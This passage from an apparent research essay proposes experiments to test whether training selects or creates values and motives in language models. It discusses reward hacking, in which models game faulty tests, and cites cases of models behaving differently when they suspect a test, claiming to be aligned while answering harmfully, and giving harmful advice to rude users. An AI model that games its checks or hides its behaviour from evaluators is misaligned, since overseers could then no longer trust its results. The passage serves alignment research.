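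The main drawback is the computing time. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours per model, so training nine models, three at each of three doses, would take about 180,000. They also found that adding documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit. A smaller version of the experiment could start all nine models from one checkpoint and vary only that last tenth, which would take roughly 18,000 hours plus the time to train the checkpoint. It could not test the effect of early exposure, where Minder and colleagues found their largest differences.

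### The price of three values

Researchers could also fine-tune one model towards a common value, a rare one and an invented one, and count the training examples needed before each value determines half of the model's answers in new situations. The common value might be putting loyalty to friends above fairness to strangers, the rare one refusing credit for shared work, and the invented one a belief that it is wrong to separate things that came as a pair. Researchers would then repeat the test while allowing only 10, 100, 1,000 or more parameters to change.

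If training selects existing values, the common value should take the fewest examples and parameters to train, and the invented one the most. If training creates values, all three should take similar amounts, provided they are equally complicated. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length would express these amounts in bits. Measuring them matters because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training.

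The differences could be easy to miss. If each example doubles the odds of a value, a value that starts at odds of 1 to 10 becomes more likely than not after 4 examples, and one that starts at 1 to 1,000,000 does so after 20. A 100,000-fold difference in starting odds becomes a fivefold difference in the number of examples needed. Researchers should start with one example and repeatedly double the number, because 1,000 examples might bring all three values close to their maximum.

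Studies of factual knowledge suggest that the method can work. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned models on the identifier codes of medical terms. The models learned codes sooner and more accurately when they already had partial knowledge of them. The paper suggests, somewhat speculatively, that fine-tuning mostly moved probability from many unlikely codes to the correct one.

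A fourth value would help to calibrate the test. Researchers would invent it, teach it to the model, and then train the model on other material until the value no longer showed. Bringing it back should take less training than teaching the model an invented value it had never learned. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) makes a related comparison. It gives the same 1,000 examples of a behaviour to models that were earlier taught an invented profile, such as one that includes a preference for owls, and to models that were not. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) searches for hidden behaviours by restricting the trainable parameters.

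Two controls are necessary. Some runs should use the same situations with randomly assigned choices, to show how much of the change comes from learning the format. The test situations should also be equally similar to the training examples for all three values, because Li and colleagues found that harmful behaviour fades as situations become less like the training data. Even with these controls, if the model learned the invented value with little training, that wouldn't show the value was latent. The model already understands pairs and separation, and might quickly combine them into a new rule. Comparing how much training each value needs is more informative than measuring the amount for any one value.

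### Long runs at equal distance

The last design tests motives. Researchers start from one checkpoint and train two copies for thousands of updates on the same coding tasks, one with rewards from real tests and the other with coin tosses. They compare the copies when both are equally far from the starting model, because a model that has moved further has had more room to change in any respect. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) uses this idea to limit how much reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can change a model's safety. A standard bound of this kind is

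change in a trait's rate ≤ √(D × p(1 − p)),

where p is the starting rate and D is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions. If p is 10% and D is 0.04, the rate can change by at most 6 points. Researchers should match the distance on the test prompts as well as the coding tasks, since two copies could be equally far from the start on code but not in conversation.

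The tests then distinguish between motives that earned the same reward in training. Some tasks would have faulty checks, so a program could pass without doing what the user wanted. Others would tell the model that nobody will grade the work. Researchers could also change what the model believes the grader will reward, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. A model motivated by reward should do what it believes the grader will reward, one motivated to help should do what the user wants, and one acting from habit should behave much the same in every case.

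Under selection, any motive that becomes common should already appear at a measurable rate in the starting model. Simple reward training also favours the motive with a head start. In their analysis of reward hacking, Li and colleagues show that if two answers to a prompt earn the same reward and prompts share no parameters, the logarithm of their ratio changes at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V),

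where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the answers and V is the probability of passing. Suppose a model solves a task properly half the time and games the tests a tenth of the time, and both kinds of program pass. Treating each kind as a single answer gives (0.5 − 0.1)(1 − 0.6) = 0.16, so proper solutions pull further ahead until every program passes. If gaming overtook them in most runs, researchers would have to check whether it earned more reward on other tasks, in which case selection could still explain its growth.

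If training creates motives, a motive missing from the starting sample and from early training answers should become common in most runs with true rewards and in none with random rewards. A difference between these runs wouldn't by itself show creation, because true rewards can also select a rare motive that random rewards would leave rare.

Pooling passing programs across tasks can make a model seem more inclined to game tests when its behavior on each task hasn't changed in that respect. Suppose a model writes the same number of programs for each of two tasks. On the first, 80% pass, and a quarter of those game the tests. On the second, 20% pass, and three quarters of those game the tests. Gaming then accounts for 35% of all passing programs. If training makes every program pass without changing the share of passing programs that game either task, the pooled figure rises to 50%. Researchers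 should calculate the share for each task and then average the shares.

The random-reward control may also change the model's character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) builds on a finding that fine-tuning on invalid mathematical solutions makes models more inclined to evil. Rewarding programs by coin toss might have a similar effect, because it sometimes rewards wrong ones. Including some random-reward runs on tasks the model nearly always solves would show whether this matters, since those runs would reward few wrong programs.

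### Predicted results

| Design | If training selects | If training creates |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss rewards across checkpoints | Common traits usually take over, and rare ones only by chance | A trait missing at the start becomes common in most runs |
| Majority votes on meaning | The leading category on each prompt approaches 100% | A category that led nowhere wins on most prompts |
| Twin base models | The trait's final rate rises with its frequency in pretraining | All twins end at about the same rate |
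| The price of three values | Common is cheapest, then rare, then invented | Equally complicated values cost about the same |
| Long runs at equal distance | Any motive that grows was measurable in the starting model | A motive missing at the start appears in most true-reward runs and in no random ones |

### What could spoil the results

A judge model may share the trait it is meant to detect. A judge that tends to flatter could score flattery as fairness, and the error would look like a finding about the trained model. Domingues and colleagues reduced this risk by using two judges from different developers. The judge must also stay fixed during training. In the moral tournament run by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the model judged its own arguments, and training made its judgements less consistent.

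Rare traits need even more care because false alarms can outnumber real cases. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 3,000 responses produce about 30 false alarms, while a trait that appears in 1 in 1,000 responses produces three real cases, so people would have to read everything the judge flagged. They would also notice when the judge had identified the act correctly but the motive was different. *Story Imprinting* found that Kimi-K2.6 gave harmful advice to rude users even without training on stories about sabotage. The researchers read some of the conversations, and the model seemed to be withdrawing its safe advice because it took the insult as a rejection, which is closer to sycophancy than malice.

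When training makes a model less coherent, its values can also appear to change. Suppose 10 of 100 answers flatter the user before training, and training turns 50 of the other 90 into gibberish. Flattery rises from 10% to 20% of the readable answers, even though the number of flattering answers stays the same. Mukherjee and colleagues excluded any test in which at least a quarter of the responses were degenerate, but smaller losses of coherence can still distort a rate. Reporting separate counts of flattering, incoherent and refused answers would reveal the problem. A test of ability would also help, although Costa and Vicente found that models can become worse at keeping characters consistent without scoring detectably worse on a knowledge test.

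A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. During the o3 training run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, the model mentioned this possibility more and more often, so a value could seem to change when only the model's suspicion had. Removing the answers that mention a test would not solve this, because a model can suspect one without writing it down. A better experiment would place the important choice inside a long, ordinary task and compare versions that look more and less like tests. Asking the model about its values would not replace this experiment, because its answers may not match its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data, and some of the resulting models produced harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned AI systems.

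Most of these experiments are affordable only with small models, which may not behave like large ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and the effect was concentrated in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Size can't be the only cause, since Domingues and colleagues measured a large shift in a 14-billion-parameter model. But Minder and colleagues' early comments helped more when they used a larger model and more data. Researchers should run each experiment at three or more model sizes and look for a trend before applying a result to leading models.

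### The best design for its cost

The most informative experiment for the computing it uses would probably compare how much data and how many parameters fine-tuning needs to get a model to express each of three values. Three values, eight dataset sizes, five limits on the number of parameters and four runs of each make 480 short fine-tuning runs. If each took an hour on one processor, the whole experiment would use about 2% of the computing needed for one of Tice and colleagues' base models. Researchers would know that one of the values is new, so they could compare the others with it. The results could also show that a value is somewhere between "latent" and "absent".

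The twin models would provide stronger evidence about where a value comes from, because only that experiment changes the pretraining data. The cheaper experiment could show which values justify the expense of training twins. If a rare value took nearly as much training to instill as an invented one, researchers could add examples of the rare value to a twin's pretraining data and see whether instilling it then took less training.
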